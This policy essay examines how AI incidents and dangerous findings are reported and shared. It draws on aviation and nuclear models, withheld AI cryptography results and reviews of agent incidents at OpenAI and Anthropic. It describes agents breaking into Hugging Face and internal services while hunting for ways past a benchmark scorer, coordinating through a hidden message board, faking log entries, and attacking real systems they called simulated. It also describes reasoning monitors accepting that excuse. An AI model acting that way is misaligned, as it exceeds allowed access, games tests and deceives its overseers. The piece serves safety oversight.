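| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings in full | Restrict access, add safeguards to their models, and move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027 |
| US agencies | What the companies reported | Assess the threat, and tell operators of sensitive networks which encryption methods to remove |
| Britain's cyber agency | Enough to call the discovery valid | Tell British organisations that their existing deadlines, which start in 2030, are not optional |
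| Cloudflare | Enough to call it "a big deal" | Upgrade its own services and urge others to do the same |
| Everyone else | That some encryption is weaker than experts had thought | Move to post-quantum encryption without knowing what to replace first |

The companies could withhold many details because their general advice was useful without them. Post-quantum encryption relies on different mathematics, so an organisation that switches to it is protected whichever older method turns out to be weak. The Medicare portal's staff, by contrast, could not fix the flaw until someone told them where it was.

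Even so, withholding the method's name slows repairs. A hospital group might have 120 systems, 30 of which use the weak method, and staff who can upgrade ten systems a month. If the staff knew which method was weak, they could upgrade all 30 in three months. If they had to choose systems at random, they would upgrade only seven or eight of the 30 in that time.

The advice also started to reveal the secret. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used on websites, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, concluded from the methods it singled out that a common family of 256-bit elliptic curves was probably broken or much weaker than thought. Prince advised people to assume the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common method.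 Valsorda may be wrong, but advice specific enough to help operators set priorities will usually give attackers a clue too.

### What markets did with partial news

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while cybersecurity stocks soared. Bitcoin's owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so investors wanted to know the name that the companies had withheld. Within hours of the NSA's warning, someone moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets, all inactive since the network's first year, to addresses in newer, more secure formats.

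The fall was partly a reaction to mixed messages. The NSA had called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other agencies played down the immediate danger. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but slow to develop, though nobody explained that at the time. People were already nervous because of rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with consequences for encryption. An unnamed US official eventually told Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food.

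Tiered notice also gives people in the upper tiers time to trade on what they know. A sender could make recipients promise not to, much as companies restrict trading by staff who have seen unpublished results.

### What secrecy can hide

Keeping a method of attack secret protects the public, but the same secrecy can hide a slow response. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", and by withholding the dates they have made that impossible for outsiders to check. The dates would probably help an attacker much less than the methods would. (Companies can also use safety as an excuse for concealing embarrassing results, a problem discussed in the previous section.)

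The NSA, which received the news, also has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems, but it also breaks other countries' codes, and a weakness that only it understands is valuable for spying. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, and notes that only people with access to classified information can say. There is no public evidence that it did, but the possibility is a good reason not to let the NSA alone decide when everyone else finds out.

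Soghoian, an independent security expert, also complains that the public has only been given "breadcrumbs". Academic cryptographers have mostly stayed quiet, and Soghoian understands that those who know the details had to promise secrecy. NIST (2026), which sets the civilian encryption standards, urged organisations to speed up their move and prioritised critical systems, but gave no details of the unpublished findings. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline. Small organisations would probably suffer most, since they have few specialists who can interpret a vague warning.

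*Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it shared the American concerns, and that German authorities did not rule out shortening their deadlines. But European officials and researchers fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies to tell them whether their systems are secure, *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports. Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, said that exploiting the discovery would remain "the domain of national security" and that criminals were unlikely to manage it. That is more reassuring for bank customers than for governments worried about foreign spies.

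Restrictions on one finding can also grow into restrictions on a whole field. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). They said the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. Some foreign cryptographers might then lose access to their own research. By 8 December the NSA had denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

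Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts believe research controls would harm national security. Their objection seems stronger against a long pause than a short one. Keeping findings secret for a few weeks can give defenders a head start, but foreign researchers can do the same mathematics, and one of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months.

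### Letting outsiders check a secret

Independent reviewers can answer part of this objection. A small group of cryptographers, including some from other countries, could read the full findings and check whether the public advice fits them, when the companies made their discoveries, and how long they took to report them. Soghoian wants cryptographers briefed and allowed to talk, with NIST speaking for the government instead of the NSA. Reviewers are of little use to the public if they have promised complete secrecy, so they would need to agree beforehand on what they could publish, such as whether the companies reported within a week and whether each redaction had a good reason. However, every reviewer could leak too, and a government may refuse to give foreign reviewers security clearance.

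Setting a release date would stop temporary secrecy from becoming permanent by default. Ninety days is far too short for encryption that organisations will need years to replace. The companies could instead promise to publish their methods once most critical systems have moved, and set a fixed date beyond which any delay would need an independent panel's approval. Waiting is also risky, because spies are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and people who don't know which method is weak will keep using it.

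Some facts could come out much sooner than the methods. A company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its report on the day it tells the government. This short code reveals nothing useful about the report, but once the company releases the text, anyone can use the code to check that the text has not changed since that day.

A public summary should cover what to do, how urgent it is, what remains safe, what the sender is withholding and why, and when the next update will come. The 5 December statement covered most of this, but it gave no date for an update and no guidance on which systems to upgrade first. Publishing it with the NSA's warning, issued three days earlier, would probably have prevented some of the confusion.

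These remedies work less well for biology. The company in the invented example may never be able to publish its test tasks or the model's answers. It could still publish when it got the result, when it told the government, and whether independent reviewers thought its safeguards were adequate.

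## Turning reports into safety knowledge that others can use

When an AI agent alters pharmacy orders, the pharmacist needs to know which orders to hold, while other developers need to know why the agent altered them and whether their own tests could go wrong in the same way. Producing this more general knowledge takes several steps, any of which can fail. The table shows these steps for the invented pharmacy incident, in which an agent under test edited real orders instead of practice ones.

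| Step | In the pharmacy case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Keep the logs, the agent's instructions, the practice site and the model itself | Nobody can work out later why the agent used the real site |
| Describe the event in common terms | Record it as "agent acted on a live system during a test" | A search for similar events misses it |
| Investigate the cause | Find out whether the agent confused the two sites or knew which was real | Engineers fix the wrong thing |
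| Compare cases | Look at it beside other agents that left a practice site | A recurring fault looks like bad luck |
| State the lesson | "Before a test, block the live version of any site you have copied" | Other developers read an interesting story and change nothing |
| Deliver it | Send it to the people who set up agent tests | It stays with lawyers and policy staff |
| Check adoption | Ask each developer what share of its tests now block the live site | Everyone assumes that everyone else has acted |

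A company will usually do some of the early work because it has to repair its own systems. It has less reason to do the later work, which mostly benefits its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum points to aviation and nuclear energy as models. Both industries built institutions to do the later work after accidents that an earlier warning might have prevented.

### Aviation's confidential reports

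On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA employs people who understand flying and has no power to punish a pilot. The FAA still funds the system.

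A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened on a form that has a separate strip for a name and contact details. At least two analysts read the report, and they may telephone the reporter to clarify details. Many of the analysts are retired pilots or controllers. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it as proof that the person reported, and keeps no copy of the name. Before a report enters the public database, NASA also removes the airline's name and other details that could identify someone.

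If a report describes a hazard that somebody could fix, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts whoever is responsible for it but can't order a repair. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter that retells selected reports, so pilots can learn from a colleague's mistake in a few minutes.

People who file reports get limited immunity. The FAA may not use their reports against them. If it learns of a violation some other way, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the pilot reported the violation within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

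NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. The volume is useful because twenty complaints about the same chart suggest that the chart is bad, rather than that one pilot was tired. But NASA receives too many reports to analyze them all fully.

NASA's independence is probably the hardest part of this system to reproduce. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examined nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by agencies that don't regulate. In a US equivalent for AI, the organization receiving reports would need to understand frontier models, have no power to punish anyone, and be independent of developers and the White House, but no existing agency obviously meets these requirements.

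### Peer exchange in nuclear power

The nuclear industry also missed a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but nothing reached the staff at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. In March 1979 operators there made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

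American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work, and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

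INPO also analyses events at individual plants and sends the lessons to all the others. For the most serious events it issues recommendations, and the next visiting team checks whether the plant has carried them out. Aviation's confidential system has no such check, since NASA can only send an alert. After the Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989.

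Nuclear power companies cooperate partly because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. In 1979 most of them also sold electricity in separate territories, so a company lost no customers by helping another run its reactor better. A government regulator also backed the arrangement and could close a plant.

### Why AI is harder

Removing names from a report does little to hide its source in an industry with so few companies. If a report described a thousand agents attacking an AI platform during a cybersecurity test, anyone who followed the news would know that the company was OpenAI. A receiver could hide the source better by waiting until it had several similar cases and publishing one notice about all of them, but this would delay the warning.

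The aviation system also shields people who report problems from the regulator's fines. An AI engineer who reports a bad test is more likely to fear their employer, who may be able to identify them if only five people worked on it. A waiver of government fines would not protect the engineer from dismissal or claims for breach of confidentiality, so a similar system for AI engineers would need to add those protections.

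AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson about its cockpit stays useful, while a lesson about one model's behaviour may be out of date within months. In a test that recreated one of its incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 engaged in such behaviour about 30% of the time. Lessons about how to set up a test should last longer than lessons about a particular model.

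AI companies compete with each other much more than nuclear utilities did. They want the same customers, and an account of what went wrong in training can reveal how a company trains its models. But they share some of the nuclear industry's fear of a backlash against the whole industry. When Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* described intense bipartisan hostility to frontier models.

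Finally, some people would use AI safety lessons to do harm, for example by finding a jailbreak, whereas aviation hazards such as bad weather do not change in response to accident reports. An AI system may also interfere with the evidence of what it did, which an aircraft does not do. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published on 6 October 2026, the research organisation METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

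### The warnings OpenAI had before July

The Hugging Face breach is the best available case for studying how an AI company learns, because both OpenAI and outsiders published long accounts of it. OpenAI's technical report shows that parts of the company had relevant information weeks before the attack.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents were leaving notes for one another. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within a week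 agents had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to each other. The company had plenty of observations, but nobody compared the May sighting with the June alert and asked why agents in separate tests were messaging each other.

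How people classified the events may have contributed. OpenAI says in its running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A security team that finds an intruder will close the vulnerability, whereas a team that studies model behaviour would also ask what made the agents look for one and whether they would look for another.

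OpenAI's planned remedy is a protocol for escalating misalignment. It will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can decide to stop a test or notify an affected party. This is a sensible response to what happened on 27 June, and other developers could copy it fairly easily. Some other items in the plan seem harder to copy, such as improving the "coverage, sensitivity, and consistency" of the models that score behaviour in training. An outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had done that.

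### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found and, unusually for a report of this kind, how far readers should trust it.

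The investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid anything. OpenAI chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Their scope also excluded the use of message boards in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

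The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They first worked from about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

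The extra data changed their understanding. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a name that appeared throughout the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent assigning work to hundreds of others. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a less detailed and partly mistaken account.

Even six days was too short for the investigators to read everything. Most transcripts were extremely long, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them, using around $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would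 have detected any.

### Evidence that will still be there

The investigation also shows what a rule on preserving evidence should cover. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must keep. Hoefer notes that the October federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, reconstruction of the agents' actions, root-cause analysis and after-action reports.

Ordinary logs would not have been enough here. Many transcripts were missing some activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, although the ones investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to alter it. The investigators thought alteration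 unlikely but could not rule it out. A log that recorded the time of every action and that agents could not access would have prevented much of this uncertainty.

Access to the model matters as much as access to the logs. The investigators could not question or re-run the unreleased model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is prudent, but a rule could require developers to keep a secure way for investigators to run it.

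Anthropic's study of its own incidents shows what they might have learned. Its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises after being told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. If the model had mistaken the internet for a simulation, clearer signs that the systems were real should have stopped it, but mostly they did not, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

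*Model Incrimination*, a paper on working out why models misbehave, recommends a similar procedure of reading the model's reasoning for possible explanations, then changing its environment to test them. A model can act badly without having a bad motive, and according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have largely found benign explanations. Anthropic's result pointed the other way, and a company that had kept only the logs could not have obtained it.

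### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents behind the breach were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. When OpenAI disclosed the breach, the obvious explanation had been that they were trying to steal the answers to their test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. ExploitGym's designers estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the programs in the benchmark unintentionally had this problem. The agents looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway, and that search led to the attack.

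The two explanations imply different fixes. If agents steal answers, developers should hide the answers better. If impossible tasks lead agents to search more and more widely for ways to cheat, developers should check that each task has a solution, or give agents an acceptable way to say that it has none. The second fix takes little work, and any company that tests agents can use it. OpenAI had asked for an examination of whether the test contributed. It had an interest in an answer that blamed the test, but that answer was probably also the most useful one for other developers.

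Impossible tasks don't excuse what the agents did, because they recognised that the attack was outside their task and still joined in. OpenAI also found that some of its training may have reinforced the habit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it.

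Comparing three incidents makes the pattern clearer. In each, an agent was missing something it needed and looked for a substitute where it should not have. In May, an OpenAI agent could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet and spent a long time looking for another way to get them. An Anthropic model filed real visa applications after its practice page failed to load. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal had just failed at another health website. Three cases from two companies do not prove a general rule, and they varied enormously in severity. But they suggest that any developer could test an agent by removing a file or breaking a link and checking where it looks next.

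### The reviews that followed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents, all in test environments from the outside firm Irregular. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so it's not surprising that nobody had come across them by chance.

Preparing for METR's outside investigation improved Anthropic's internal review before METR started work. The review had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

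Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they thought they were in a simulation. After the longer study it blamed two faults in the models: reasoning biased towards carrying on, and recklessness. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements. It deserves credit for a correction that made its own models look worse. But any developer that had followed the July lesson would have fixed its network settings and left its models alone. Early lessons should therefore carry a date and a warning that they may change.

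Other cases came from outside the companies. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The model was meant to have internet access, so learning to disconnect the network would not have been enough there either. OpenAI's wider review of past runs also uncovered the Medicare breach.

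One detailed public report prompted searches that uncovered events up to six months older. No law required Anthropic to search. A regulator could make such searches routine. When a serious incident reveals a new kind of failure, every large developer would have a set period to search its own records for the same failure and report how it searched. A company that found nothing after checking a tenth of its runs should have to disclose that fraction.

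### Who should investigate

The developer can start investigating within minutes, knows its systems, and can test an explanation by re-running the model. But it also chooses which questions to ask and has a reason to prefer explanations that call for easy fixes. Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter of 9 September illustrates the problem (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company, and asked for a list of them. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

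An evaluator working under an agreement with the developer adds skill and some independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI beyond computing credits, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report included more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

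METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that these considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who needs the next invitation cannot be as blunt as one who can investigate without one. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident. That seems a little unfair to a team that got far more from OpenAI than the original two days promised, but Jackson and Ford's complaint about the terms is reasonable.

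The terms vary a lot between engagements. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could at least tell readers about the redactions. Anthropic's agreement for the four cybersecurity incidents looks better because it provides an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the incident period, and staff who may share confidential information. But Anthropic chose those terms and could offer worse ones next time.

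A public board could investigate without being invited. Mackenzie Arnold and Llerena of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the breach. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. Senators and the Alabama attorney general have opened inquiries, and subpoenas can produce documents. But prosecutors look for violations of the law, and engineers who expect a prosecution will answer through their lawyers.

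The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, shows one way around this problem. It can issue subpoenas but cannot fine anyone, and the law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical staff, who work under the board's direction. When the board recommends that the FAA make a change, the FAA has to reply, though it can refuse.

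A board for AI would have drawbacks. Crash investigations often take a year or more. An AI model would be obsolete by then, so the board would need to publish preliminary findings within weeks. It would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, and it could come under political pressure, particularly if it were organizationally close to the White House.

The best arrangement probably combines all three. Developers should investigate every incident first, because nobody else can start the same day. For serious incidents, a public board should choose the outside evaluator, set the questions and decide on redactions, with developers paying through a common levy. The evaluator would then depend on the board for future work. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which European rules do not require even when a company reports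 one. A board could start with a few investigations a year. If each used as much computing as METR's six days of work, ten would cost about $4 million before salaries, which is very little for this industry.

### From a finding to a changed practice

An investigation is of little use if the developer doesn't act on its findings. GovAI would require developers to write plans to fix the failures, have someone check that they make the changes, and ensure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. It also wants more reliable ways to establish whose agent was responsible for an incident, because developers can't learn from incidents that nobody can trace.

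The follow-up matters most when a company wants to restart. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after it shut down the compromised service. In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA now ask developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. A stricter version would require developers to explain in writing why the agents had behaved as they did. That might have delayed the July tests long enough for someone to read the messages.

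Lessons from the summer's incidents have already reached other organisations. Anthropic built evaluations that recreate parts of incidents at Anthropic and other companies, including a situation inspired by the Hugging Face breach. One evaluation sets a task that can only be solved by going beyond the permitted limits. Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, could turn an OpenAI failure into a test without any formal channel between them because OpenAI had published enough detail.

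Anthropic also used its incidents to test safeguards. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic published the full transcript, so other developers can use it to test whether their own monitors make the same mistake.

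Standards followed in the October guidance, which advises developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels and to state the limits of each task clearly. Both recommendations closely fit the summer's failures, and they appeared less than two months after the OpenAI and METR reports. However, there is no equivalent of INPO's visiting teams to check which developers follow the guidance.

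Some lessons are too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum has used its members' sharing agreement to work on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. For example, a question about how a virus enters human cells could come from a student or from someone planning a weapon. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, the shared information went into documents on emerging practice for model outputs and into related evaluation datasets, covering cyber and biological risks.

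An example shows why both are useful. Suppose several companies pool 200 prompts, and their experts agree that a model should answer the 100 harmless ones and refuse the 100 dangerous ones. One company's model refuses 95 of the dangerous prompts but also 40 of the harmless ones. Another company's model refuses 70 of the dangerous prompts and 5 of the harmless ones. If the companies tested only the dangerous prompts, the first model would simply look safer. From the full set, the first company can see that it is turning away many legitimate scientists, and the second can see that it has 30 dangerous answers to fix. The practice document would help fix them by explaining what a safe but useful answer contains, such as general biology without laboratory steps.

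The dataset would lose its value as a test if companies trained their models on its 200 prompts, because a model could learn those prompts and still fail on new ones. The group could hold back 50 prompts only for testing. It would also need to replace old prompts as models and attacks change.

The Forum said in February that it aimed to share more about these resources later in the year, and to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to publish. Small developers probably need them most, since few can afford their own biosecurity experts. A trusted evaluator could give them much of the benefit without showing them the prompts, by running the test for them and returning the scores with a description of the kinds of question their model handled badly.

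## Checking whether a channel works

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum said that its sharing agreement had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". In its February update, it had said only that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve. Neither document includes figures for how many jailbreaks the members exchanged, how quickly they fixed them, or how many firms contributed. In September, the Forum's list of publications still included no report on how the channel had performed.

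The claim may well be true, but nobody outside the member firms can check it. The Forum could publish some numbers without helping an attacker. For example, it could say that members had tested 40 shared jailbreaks on their own models and found that 25 worked.

### Five measures

The people who run a channel can learn a lot from five numbers if someone records a few dates and outcomes for each report.

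| Measure | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Median of (date a recipient who can act reads the notice − date the sender detected the problem) | It ignores the time before detection and hides the slowest cases |
| Action share | Reports that led to action ÷ reports received | Recipients may count trivial actions |
| Channel share | Known incidents first reported through the channel ÷ all known incidents | Nobody can count the incidents that stayed hidden |
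| Contributor share | Participants that sent at least one report ÷ all participants | A company that sends one report a year counts as much as one that sends fifty |
| Repeat share | Known incidents with a cause already reported ÷ all known incidents | It depends on how broadly the operator defines a cause |

If five notices took 1, 2, 4, 9 and 60 days to reach someone who could act, the median is 4 days and the average is about 15. The median better reflects the usual delay, but the 60-day delay may be the one that did the damage, so the operator should publish the longest delay too. A notice that nobody has read yet should count as slower than all the others, because leaving it out would make the channel look faster than it is.

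Suppose 20 AI companies run a channel for reporting problems with their agents. Most reports describe near misses or weaknesses, so there are more reports than incidents.

| | January to June | July to December | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Reports that led to action | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Known incidents | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Incidents first reported through the channel | 5 | 10 | 15 |
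| Incidents with a cause already reported | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Companies that sent a report | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| **Median delay** | 6 days | 3 days | 4 days |
| **Action share** | 50% | 30% | 38% |
| **Channel share** | 50% | 71% | 63% |
| **Contributor share** | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| **Repeat share** | 10% | 36% | 25% |

Reports rose by two thirds in the second half of the year. This could mean companies were reporting more of their problems, or that they had more problems. The channel share suggests better reporting, since companies were first to report twice as many incidents as before, while outsiders were first to find four, down from five. Companies may also have been using agents more. If they ran 1 million agent tasks in the first half and 2 million in the second, known incidents fell from 10 to 7 per million tasks. The operator can't calculate this rate without asking members roughly how many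 tasks they run.

The number of reports that led to action didn't change, even though 20 more reports arrived. Either the extra reports were trivial or the recipients had no time for them. To find out which, someone independent could read a sample of the 35 reports from the second half that led to no action. Grading reports by severity would also help, because a 30% action share would be much less worrying if recipients had acted on every severe report. The grades could be based on something like the Forum's proposed rating system for jailbreaks, which Ferreira described.

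Some of the rise in repeats was bound to happen, because few causes were on file in January and many more were by July. The test of the channel is whether the companies that repeated a failure had received the warning. If four of the five had, the channel delivered the lesson to those four, but they didn't use it.

Even with a contributor share of 60%, the channel could depend heavily on one member. If one company sent 48 of the 80 reports, the other 11 contributors would average fewer than three each, and the channel would lose most of its reports if that company left.

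Of the five measures, the channel share probably overstates how well the channel works the most, because it leaves out incidents that nobody disclosed. A method ecologists use to count fish gives a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose outsiders found 12 incidents on their own during the year, and 3 of them were among the 15 that companies had reported first. The channel therefore included a quarter of the incidents outsiders found. If it also included a quarter of all other incidents, the true total is 15 × 12 ÷ 3 = 60, and 36 are still unknown.

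That estimate is fragile, since an overlap of 5 instead of 3 would lower it to 36 incidents. It also assumes that companies are no more likely to report incidents that outsiders would find anyway than other incidents. If they are more likely to, the true total is higher. Still, an operator who claimed to catch 63% of incidents should have to explain why the figure isn't closer to 25%.

### What experts expected and companies promised

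There is little direct evidence on whether information channels for AI risk work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, November 2024) is a survey of what experts expected to work. It asked 76 experts from AI safety and the fields at risk whether each of 27 measures that AI developers could take would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias.

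Safety incident reporting and security information sharing, which the survey treated as a single measure, ranked highest. Between 70% and 91% of the experts agreed that it would be effective, depending on the risk, and 98% thought it was technically feasible. For measures taken before release, 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessments would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits would be.

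These are opinions about an ideal version of the measure. Uuk and colleagues list as a limitation that their study assumed measures would be legally required, well executed, and overseen by competent regulators. The Medicare notice, which sat in an inbox for a day and a half, met none of those conditions. Only 7.9% of the sample, about six people, worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what the companies that would file the reports thought. And because it combined reporting with sharing, its results can't be used to assess the Forum's argument for keeping them separate.

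A year later, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined what companies had promised. They work or have worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which are the policies on catastrophic risk published after the Seoul summit. The 65 grading criteria came largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework got a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases like "we may consider". The median overall score was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

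One criterion was sharing information with industry peers and government bodies.

| Company | Overall score | Sharing with peers and governments | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 90% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 90% | No |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | 75% | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | No |
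| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | No |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | No |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | No |

Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored highest because they specified what they would share and with whom. For example, Anthropic committed to notifying the US government if a model needed more than its second level of protection. OpenAI mentioned working with governments and industry but didn't specify what it would share. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

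The six Forum members scored from 10% to 90%, although all six had signed the same sharing agreement in March 2025. The scores therefore measure how well a company's framework describes its sharing and may have little to do with how much it shares. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded only the frameworks, so a company that shares well but has a vague document will score poorly. A company can also share less than it promised, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results.

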